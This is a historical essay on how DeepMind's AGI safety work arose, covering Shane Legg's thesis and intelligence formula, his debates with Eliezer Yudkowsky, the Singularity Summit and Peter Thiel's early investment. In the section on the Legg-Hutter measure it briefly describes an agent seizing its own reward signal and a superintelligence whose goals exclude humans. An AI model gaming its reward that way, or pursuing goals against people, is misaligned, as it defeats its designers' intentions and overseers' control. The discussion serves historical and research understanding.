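# The origins of DeepMind's AGI safety work: Shane Legg, the Singularity Summit, rationalist contacts and Google

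## The people, the institutions and the question of influence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its own deep-learning group, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. The founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, and Legg had written about the dangers of AGI before they started the company. Google DeepMind now has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

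A few people in California and Oxford had worried about the risks of AGI for years before DeepMind started, and some of them met its founders early. How much the company's safety work owes to them, to the founders and to Google depends first on who was around at the time.

### Who was there, and when

The oldest of the institutions is the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky then came to fear superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. From 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff looked for ways to identify and manage the risks, a subject most AI scientists ignored at the time. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January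 2013.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study existential risk. It closed in 2024. Bostrom also spoke at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford in 2006. Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel launched the conference, and the Singularity Institute ran it every year until 2012.

The Summit drew a wider range of speakers than its name suggests. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007, and the 2010 programme included the magician and debunker James Randi. Hassabis and Legg both spoke that year, in San Francisco. Speakers were in the same building as Yudkowsky and Thiel, but their presence is poor evidence that they agreed with either of them.

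Legg, a New Zealander, had older links to this world. Before his doctorate he worked at WebMind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and in the early 2000s the two of them brought the term "artificial general intelligence" into use. He finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, and the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for it. Goertzel spoke at every Summit from 2007 to 2010, and Hutter spoke in 2009. Legg thus belonged to a circle of researchers who wanted to build AGI, which overlapped with Yudkowsky's circle but was distinct from it. This makes Yudkowsky's influence on Legg harder to assess, since any idea Legg picked up from Goertzel or Hutter shouldn't be credited to Yudkowsky, even if all four men attended the same conference.

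The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, the forum he set up in 2009. Many of its members were concerned with AI risk. Legg answered questions on LessWrong about the dangers of AI in June 2011, when DeepMind was already running.

According to *Demis Hassabis*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who worked on the hit video game *Theme Park* at 17, founded the games company Elixir Studios and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. He met Legg there in 2009, when Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. Suleyman, the third founder, had worked in charities and public policy. The goal of the company they started was "solving intelligence", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

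Google Brain began in 2011, a year after DeepMind, so it had no part in DeepMind's founding. The effective altruism (EA) movement got its name at the end of 2011. It directs money and careers to where its members think they do the most good, including work on AI risk.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom opens FHI at Oxford; the Singularity Institute turns to the risks of AI |
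| 2006 | First Singularity Summit, at Stanford |
| 2008 | Legg completes *Machine Super Intelligence* |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens; Legg and Hassabis meet in London |
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind; Hassabis and Legg speak at the Summit |
| 2011 | Google Brain begins; a vote in December settles on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
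| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | DeepMind and Google begin talks about semi-independence and an outside board |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain |
| 2024 | FHI closes; Google DeepMind publishes its first Frontier Safety Framework, rules for testing its models for severe risks |
| 2026 | Legg launches the DeepMind Institute, for public discussion of AGI |

### Effective altruism came too late for the founding

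When DeepMind started in 2010, the rationalist circle already had an institute, a conference and a forum, but effective altruism did not yet have a name. People often group rationalists and effective altruists together, which does little harm when describing the 2020s but is an anachronism for 2010.

*Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote to 5 December 2011. The voters, 17 people by one later account, were naming an umbrella charity for two Oxford projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" and meant it as the name of a legal entity with no public presence. The term "effective altruism" caught on slowly. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* listed it as one of eight names in circulation, and he leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving".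 He added a note in February 2013 that the community seemed to have settled the matter.

The phrase "effective altruism" is older than the vote. A contributor to a wiki for Singularity enthusiasts wrote an entry called "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003, and gave work on the Singularity as the best example of it. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" once in 2007, though he has since said that it may be too generous to credit him with coining the term. A more serious complication is that some early members say much the same people and ideas were present before the vote, on LessWrong and around the charity evaluator GiveWell. That may well be right. But for the purposes of DeepMind's founding, anyone on LessWrong in 2010 who later took up the new label belongs with the rationalists, and counting them again under EA adds nothing.

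So the date rules out the claim that an organised EA movement, with its career advice and donors, shaped DeepMind's founding. Such a movement could still have affected whom DeepMind hired later and what those people worked on.

### Four questions

"How much does DeepMind's safety work owe to these circles?" sounds like one question, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. There are at least four:

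1. Where did the founders' concern about AI come from? This is mostly about Legg: what he had read and written by 2010, and whom he had talked to.
2. Who paid at the start? Here the evidence is investment rounds and the recollections of the people in them.
3. Who supplied the staff and the research ideas? Careers and published papers bear on this, nearly all of them from after the founding.
4. Who supplied the resources and the authority to act? A team can write papers about dangerous models for years without being able to delay the release of one. Somebody has to pay for the computers and somebody has to be able to say no, and since 2014 both have depended on Google.

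A company's concerns could come from one of its founders, its first investment from someone who did not share those concerns, its researchers from a movement that had no name when the company was founded, and its computing power from a search company. Combining these into a single percentage of influence requires choosing how to weight them, and the result depends mostly on that choice.

The question of influence also depends on the type of risk. Observer reports that Hassabis distinguishes societal risks, where bad actors misuse AI, from technical risks, where a system behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Yudkowsky's institute worked mainly on a technical risk, studying how to design an advanced system that stays friendly as it develops. Even if DeepMind's researchers drew their alignment problems from that work, the company's tests for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, may have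 other origins.

### Contact, influence and necessity

Suppose a friend introduces the founder of a small company to an investor at a party. Witnesses, and perhaps a photograph, show that there was contact. If the investor then puts in money that lets the founder hire two engineers she could not otherwise have paid that year, the introduction also had influence. But it was not necessary if another investor would have put in the same amount a month later and the company would have turned out much the same.

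Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. For contact a speaker list or a dated interview will do, and the early links between DeepMind's founders and the Singularity Institute are easy to document at this level. Influence takes more, ideally some sign that a person thought or acted differently afterwards. The prize for Legg's thesis is a useful test case. It proves contact, but the institute awarded it for work he had already finished, so it cannot have inspired that work. (What he had heard from people around the institute before he wrote it is another matter.)

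According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in *1843* magazine that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel. If that is right, he went to meet an investor, and his attendance is weak evidence that he was interested in the ideas.

Necessity is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The closest evidence would be which other investors the founders approached, or how comparable labs without the same contacts turned out. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, claims that Thiel's money was necessary. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said that there was "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI startup so far from a product. Mallaby interviewed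 Hassabis at length, so the claim deserves some weight. But at the event he offered it as a judgement about the investors of 2010 and did not list any who had turned DeepMind down. A founder who had focused on one backer for a year may also not have found out who else was willing to invest.

An investor can also be more or less replaceable. A substitute might have come two years later, invested half as much, or insisted on a product. A two-year delay could have made a large difference, because several groups were soon pursuing the same goal.

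### Two simple answers

One answer is that DeepMind's safety work came out of rationalist and EA circles. The strongest case for this starts in 2010, when hardly anyone in academic AI took AGI seriously, let alone its dangers. The Singularity Institute did, and it had spent years building an audience for the subject. It gave Legg a prize, and Hassabis reached an investor through its conference. If Mallaby is right, no other investor was available. Later, when the company wanted people to work on alignment full time, the rationalist and EA communities had already persuaded a number of capable young researchers that this was the most important thing they could do. On this view, Google could buy computers, but it needed other people to have started the research field already.

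The other answer is that the founders and Google deserve the credit. Legg had taken up the subject before DeepMind existed, and a 2017 profile described him as the leader of its safety work. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens and turned down more than a million dollars in today's money to study computer science. They would have tried to build AGI without the Singularity Summit, and they sought out the Singularity Institute's patron because he was useful to them. After 2014 the money came from Google, which by Mallaby's account provided nearly a billion dollars a year for research and development, far more than the early investors had put in.

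Defenders of this second view can also point to how little has changed at the top. In September 2026 Legg was still warning that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, as CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* relates. He said so as he launched the DeepMind Institute, which he leads together with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). (That Chinese report calls Hassabis DeepMind's chairman, where Observer had him as chief executive in February; the difference may be one of translation.)

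The first answer is mainly about ideas and people and the second mainly about initiative and money, so they conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about where the founders' concern came from. Mallaby remarked at the same event that every one of the early AI labs began with people saying that they mustn't destroy humanity. This may be because anyone who seriously expects to build a machine as capable as a person will sooner or later ask what it might do, even without Yudkowsky's prompting. But the founders of those labs also knew one another and shared some of their backers, so they may all have got the worry from the same few people. Mallaby's remark fits both explanations. The record of what Legg thought before he had much to do with the Singularity Institute, if there was such a time, could help decide between them.

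## Shane Legg's own writings on machine intelligence and its dangers

Legg was working on the mathematics of intelligence before the Singularity Institute existed. In 1996 he took a master's degree at the University of Auckland with a thesis on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff began developing in the 1960s. The theory describes a predictor that takes every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses their outputs to forecast what comes next. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish. But the theory gives an exact meaning to "the best possible guess", and most of what Legg later wrote about intelligence is based on it.

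He then spent two and a half years as a database programmer. The job taught him that regular office work was "totally and absolutely not for me", he told Despres in *Interview with Shane Legg* (undated, but later than his doctoral thesis). He went on to WebMind, where Ben Goertzel was trying to build a general thinking machine. The company failed in 2001.

That connection led to the revival of the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was editing a book of essays on machines with broad abilities and needed a title, and Legg suggested the phrase. They later learned that Mark Gubrud, who wrote about new technology and international security, had used it in 1997. Legg has recalled that talking about AGI in those years put you on the lunatic fringe.

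### A formula for intelligence

Legg did his doctorate at IDSIA in Switzerland, where Marcus Hutter had extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. Hutter's imaginary agent, AIXI, considers every computable world it might be in, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. In the abstract of *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg calls AIXI a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent.

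In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chess programs. They collected about 70 informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

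- The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards stand in for goals because you can't explain a goal in words to every possible agent. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it with food.
- The agent's score in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
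- The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The intelligence of the agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment that meets the condition on rewards. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with K = 3 and one with K = 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, so its total is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. Agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0, so its total is 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.094. A ranks higher, although B has a higher unweighted average (0.75 against 0.5) and a perfect score in the complex environment.

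Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, even though people tend to think of intelligence as the ability to cope with complexity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one. An agent that habitually expected answers like 58 would do badly in simple environments, and because these carry more weight, its intelligence score would be lower.

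The measure also penalises narrowness. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank, and suggested that people might do less well than expected, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

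Nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute Υ. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that the formula was only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in technical terms, on the "reference machine". Legg and Hutter were relaxed about this, because switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But even a small change can reverse a ranking. If another machine assigned 5 bits to the first environment in the toy case and 3 to the second, A's total would fall to about 0.041 and B's would rise to about 0.141. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective",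 which counts as a retreat by Hutter, who had helped to invent the measure.

### From the formula to the danger

The formula doesn't refer to human interests. An environment that rewards the agent for curing a disease counts as much as one that rewards it for spreading a disease, if their descriptions are equally long. An agent could therefore get a very high score and be catastrophic for everyone near it.

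The formula doesn't show that Legg's worry about AI grew out of his mathematics. It doesn't mention human interests, but neither does a measure of chess skill, and nobody infers from this that strong chess players are dangerous. Concluding that a high scorer would be dangerous also requires the claims that it would be powerful in the real world and that its goals might be bad for us.

Legg made the first of these claims himself, in the closing pages of his thesis. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", and gave as his reason that it could by definition achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. That is the Legg-Hutter definition almost word for word. He added that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. (*Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction to the subject, credits the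 phrase about absolute power to interviews, but it comes from the thesis.)

The claim about goals is more of an inference from the formula, at least in 2007. That year's paper describes a high-scoring agent as an impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology with many potential uses. Legg and Hutter noted that a perfect agent in control of its own reward signal could give itself the maximum reward, which they compared to a person taking drugs. Safety researchers now study this kind of behaviour as a hazard, but Legg and Hutter treated it as a philosophical objection to their framework and avoided it by making the reward part of the environment.

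Little of the thesis is about danger. The first three topics listed in the abstract are when universal agents behave optimally, how AIXI relates to the definition of intelligence, and what limits computable agents run into. The fourth and last is the "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines and whether they deserve more study.

Legg defended the thesis on 17 June 2008. According to the notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), his committee consisted of Hutter, the IDSIA researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as co-adviser, and three other professors. Legg then received the Singularity Institute's $10,000 prize, which shows that the institute thought well of the work, as might be expected when hardly anyone else was writing doctorates on superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both on the institute's staff, later cited the thesis in passing, as one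 of several works supporting the point that building AI doesn't require making a machine conscious.

### The argument with Yudkowsky

Legg's thinking about risk is easier to follow in his arguments with Yudkowsky than in his thesis. Yudkowsky called a superintelligent machine with goals that are reliably good for humanity "Friendly AI", and he wanted to know how to build one before anyone built any other kind. In September 2006, almost two years before finishing his doctorate, Legg criticised this programme in a blog post titled "Unprovability of Friendly AI", arguing that nobody could prove that a sufficiently powerful machine was friendly.

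Legg and Yudkowsky argued directly in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The post describes how he changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and decided that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. He also came to think that his careful arguments for pressing ahead despite the risk were worthless.

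Being the most responsible project in the field would not have saved him, he wrote, because he was "not being graded on a curve", and ignorance would not have excused him either. When people told him that he couldn't be sure their designs would fail, he compared this to asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He thought the only safe policy was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He admitted that he used to argue that careless rivals would get there first, but he suspected that AGI researchers found the prospect of losing a race more vivid than that of killing six billion people by mistake.

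Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendly AI completely before building a powerful AGI, and he thought this was risky for two reasons. Without a concrete design to work on, researchers would probably miss important things. Solving friendliness would also take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on doing it first would probably lose to rivals.

Yudkowsky denied that building AGI and making it friendly were separate jobs. He replied that problems of Friendly AI were problems of AGI with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable, and that you couldn't build a mind and then attach a module for doing the right thing. He said he had worked out a handful of basic problems, and that other AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

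This didn't persuade Legg. He thought that if Yudkowsky's small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods, someone else would build AGI first and the group's work would probably make no difference. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He therefore favored making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

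Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much partial safety is worth. If a year of imperfect safety work lowered the chance of disaster from 90% to 60%, Legg's policy could save a great many lives, and a project that refused to build anything until it had a proof would give up that chance. But if so few designs lead to a good outcome that a half-understood one would fail almost as surely as a careless one, building it first would achieve nothing. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, made this point to Legg, saying there was no point in getting there faster unless you knew that your plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky thought that very few designs would lead to one, but neither he nor Legg had a way to measure how few.

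They also disagreed about whether abstract study can find the important problems in advance. Yudkowsky thought it could, and he had found fatal flaws in his own 1997 designs by thinking about them, without writing any code. Legg had reason to doubt it, because nobody yet agreed on how an AGI would work.

On 31 October 2009, the same year Hassabis heard him lecture, Legg presented a nightmare scenario to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) recorded his last slide. Legg predicted that by the early 2020s, fast computers would be cheap, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on AGI designs based on the brain, and those with promising results would get time on the largest supercomputers,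 but there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. The scenario shows that Legg was not indifferent to the risk, even though he criticised Yudkowsky.

Legg had stated his view in full two years before DeepMind existed, which counts against the suspicion that he held it because it was convenient for running an AGI company. The view may still have made starting a company easier to justify. If the first powerful AGI is the one that matters, a person who worries about safety has a reason to try to build it.

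In October 2013, when DeepMind was three years old, Yudkowsky said that his own institute, MIRI, did not have to be the one to build AGI, according to notes in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). But he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AGI project that was about to finish. Its members would need to have worked with enough concern for safety "from the ground up", and he thought the necessary level was far beyond that of any AI project at the time.

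### The 2011 interview

In June 2011, about a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg answered questions that a LessWrong contributor was emailing to AI researchers. People still cite the numbers he gave, often without the wording of the questions.

In June, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. On New Year's Eve he wrote that he was once again leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. The two descriptions don't quite match, since a log-normal curve fitted to the June figures has a mean of about 2032. Both are better treated as rough guesses than as the output of a model.

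He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had built rudimentary versions of each of these abilities, but in separate systems. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. His prediction was a few years too optimistic, but far closer than most AI researchers in 2011 would have expected.

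In the question about extinction, Legg was asked for the probability of very bad consequences "as a result of badly done AI". He replied that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between this happening a million years after something like human-level AI and one year after. For the one-year case he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Since the question was about badly done AI, it isn't clear that he meant this range as the overall chance of extinction from AI, though people sometimes present it that way. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would do it efficiently. Here he acknowledged a possibility that the formula leaves open, that a very capable agent might have goals that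 don't include us.

Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

Legg repeated, in milder form, his 2008 view on whether researchers had to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to see how anyone could make one safe. He thought some theoretical issues were already worth considering, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

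In other answers, Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute more than his ranking of the risks suggests. Yudkowsky expected that a machine might improve itself to superhuman levels very quickly. Legg thought it more likely that the team who understood a human-level machine would scale it up before it began improving itself. Self-improvement might then go very fast, or hit diminishing returns and stall. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but doubted that money alone would do much good, because the main obstacle was cultural, since most researchers didn't take human-level AI seriously. He wasn't sure that persuading them would be safe either, because by the time the mainstream began to worry, companies and governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

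The same person had told Despres that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was so tricky. When asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, he said he wanted to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place.

### Since 2023

Legg's views have changed little. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he repeated the figure on Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025. His most recent warning came in September 2026, when he said that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls.

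That sounds closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Legg's in 2008, when he thought that people who put safety first would lose the race. But he objected then that nobody could secure a machine whose workings were unknown. Researchers now have powerful systems to examine, so he can ask for controls to keep pace without retracting that objection. The arms race he feared in 2011 gives him another reason to ask, and he is now a senior figure at one of the companies in the race.

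Legg's 2009 prediction that no practical theory of Friendly AI would exist by the early 2020s has held up. This supports his view of the order in which things would happen, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who warned that building AGI without such a theory would be fatal and never promised that one would arrive in time.

### Whose ideas they were

Legg's sources are clearest for his forecast of when AGI would arrive. He told Patel that he formed it in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. Kurzweil helped launch the Singularity Summit in 2006, five years later, so the forecast that made AI risk urgent for Legg did not depend on the Singularity Institute.

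Legg's account of intelligence came from Solomonoff and Hutter, and perhaps so did some of his readiness to talk about superintelligence in an academic setting. In his lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter gives the goal of AGI research as building general-purpose superintelligences and notes that this might set off a technological singularity. As Hutter's student, Legg could have heard such ideas from him without going to California.

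Goertzel shared the ambition to build AGI, and WebMind gave Legg a place to pursue it. Goertzel is a less likely source of Legg's degree of alarm. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he accepted that AGI might be an existential risk, but said he had never seen a clear argument for the institute's stronger claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably lead to disaster. Legg's range of 5% to 50% was too wide to put him firmly on either side.

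The Singularity Institute's best claim to have influenced Legg concerns the danger of machine intelligence. He attacked Friendly AI in a 2006 post and the plan for achieving it in comments in 2008, and on a 2009 slide he lamented that Friendly AI wouldn't be ready. Each time he stated the problem in Yudkowsky's terms, even though he rejected Yudkowsky's solution. If he had worked out the whole subject alone, he would probably have used his own terms.

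Still, Legg could have borrowed the vocabulary without borrowing the worry. He was not a devotee of the surrounding culture. Despres asked which values he preferred among those of the extropians, the technological optimists on whose mailing list Yudkowsky had argued in the 1990s, and Legg said he didn't know much about them. He may have been uneasy about superintelligence since reading Kurzweil, and later found he could argue about it with Yudkowsky. Or Yudkowsky may have convinced him that there was a problem, but not of the answer. Legg's writings from 2006 onwards fit both accounts, because by then he already knew Yudkowsky's work. Something he wrote at WebMind, before 2001, would be better evidence.

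## How DeepMind was founded and funded, according to participants and biographers

Legg's early writings are public and dated, so anyone can check what he thought before DeepMind existed. Hassabis left far fewer such writings. Most of the evidence for what Hassabis believed in 2009 and 2010, and for how the founders persuaded a Californian investor to back a company with no product, comes from what they and a few others told reporters once the company was famous.

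Three books cover the period. Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of deep learning, and Parmy Olson wrote *Supremacy* (2024), about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) tells Hassabis's story at greater length and draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks, because few people were present at most of the scenes and all three writers depend on them.

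### The lecture of 2009

According to Mallaby, Hassabis heard Legg lecture in 2009, and the two first bonded over the danger of superintelligence, though only they can confirm what drew them together.

Legg's half of the story is easy to believe, since he presented his nightmare scenario at Birkbeck the same year. For Hassabis, the closest thing to a record from the time is *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview The Kurzweil Library published on 12 August, two days before he spoke at the Singularity Summit. According to the interviewer, Hassabis had decided in 2005 to move on from the narrow AI in his video games to AGI, and took a doctorate in neuroscience for that purpose. He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, for instance to form a concept such as "city" from an image, and then run them on silicon without copying the brain's wiring.

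Hassabis didn't mention any danger in the interview, but that is poor evidence that he wasn't worried, because he also didn't mention the company he was about to seek money to start. The interview does help with the order of events. Hassabis wanted to build AGI about four years before he met Legg. The evidence that he worried about it comes from later recollections, and the earliest scene they describe is Legg's lecture. If Mallaby describes the lecture accurately, Legg either caused Hassabis's worry or was the first colleague to share it.

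A shared worry is also more flattering to remember in 2026 than a shared ambition. Metz's book gives more space to the ambition and to where the founders should pursue it. Legg was inclined to stay in academia, but Hassabis, who had already run a company, argued that they could raise far more money outside it. Olson stresses the founders' differences. In her telling, Suleyman wanted to fix social problems, Hassabis wanted to make scientific discoveries, and Legg was the most taken with AGI for its own sake. Suleyman knew the other two through his friendship with Hassabis's younger brother, not through the Singularity Institute.

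### San Francisco, August 2010

*(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a LessWrong post, links to recordings of both founders' talks. Legg spoke on "Universal measures of intelligence", the subject of his work with Hutter. Hassabis's talk was called "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", and neither title mentions safety. Legg also sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby.

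Hal Hodson opened his article in 1843 magazine with Hassabis on stage, pausing before the word "AGI" as though he had only then realised that he was stating his ambition aloud. Hodson reads a lot into the pause, since the word was in the title of the talk and Hassabis had used it freely in the interview two days before.

The programme of ASIM (2010), a workshop that followed the Summit, also lists Hassabis for a ten-minute slot. The workshop's subject was "substrate-independent minds", which covers emulating whole brains and transferring human minds to machines. Hassabis had just told The Kurzweil Library that anyone trying to reach AGI by emulating the brain in detail was at least 50 years away, so if he did give the talk, he spoke as a sceptic about one of the workshop's main topics.

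### How they reached Thiel

Hodson's 1843 article described Hassabis angling for an invitation for a year and called the lecture an "alibi" for meeting Thiel. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article, but he later confirmed part of the story on the record to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told them. He knew that Thiel loved chess and planned to use it to start a conversation. At a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, he found a chessboard in the living room. According to Metz's book, he caught Thiel's attention by talking about the balance between the knight and the bishop, which move quite differently but are worth about the same.

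The year of effort may be less impressive than it sounds. A year before the August 2010 Summit was around the time Hassabis met Legg, so either he settled on Thiel almost as soon as he had a partner or he is rounding up. The previous Summit was in October 2009, and anyone who missed it had to wait ten months for the next. Legg already had a prize from the organisers, so it is a little odd that the invitation would have taken a year to get.

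The accounts also differ about who deserves the credit. In Mallaby's version, as summarised in *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction, in a single sentence that names no witness and doesn't quote him. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded. Altman had no part in the deal, so his statement is good evidence of what people in Silicon Valley believed but weak evidence of what happened.

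The chess story and the introduction can both be true, since Yudkowsky could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel before Hassabis held Thiel's attention with chess. But if Hassabis was already in Thiel's living room after a year of preparation, he could have approached Thiel without help. Getting into the room was much harder, and he got there through the Singularity Institute's Summit. The Summit therefore probably did more for DeepMind than Yudkowsky's personal introduction did, though Yudkowsky had also helped to start the Summit.

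### What Founders Fund paid for, and why

Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), according to Metz and colleagues. The founders registered the company in London on 23 September 2010, so it can't have received the money before then. Metz's book gives a total of about £2 million for the first round, which would mean that others supplied about £600,000.

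Describing the investment as Thiel's is partly shorthand. In June 2026 Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Luke Nosek, one of Thiel's partners, championed DeepMind inside Founders Fund when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners autonomy, according to a summary of the interview from Shortform (2026). In this account, Thiel gave DeepMind access to the fund and Nosek argued for the investment, which puts Yudkowsky one step further from the decision.

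Thiel knew the arguments about AI risk. He had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for years, and at the 2009 Summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. A New Atlantis writer who attended reported Thiel as saying that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

That sounds like Yudkowsky's motive, but Thiel may have meant nearly the opposite. Hodson reports that in a talk at the same Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. Someone with that fear can try to save the world by speeding up AI development, as the Singularity Institute had set out to do in 2000.

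Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography. By late 2012 he refused to invest more, on the grounds that the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

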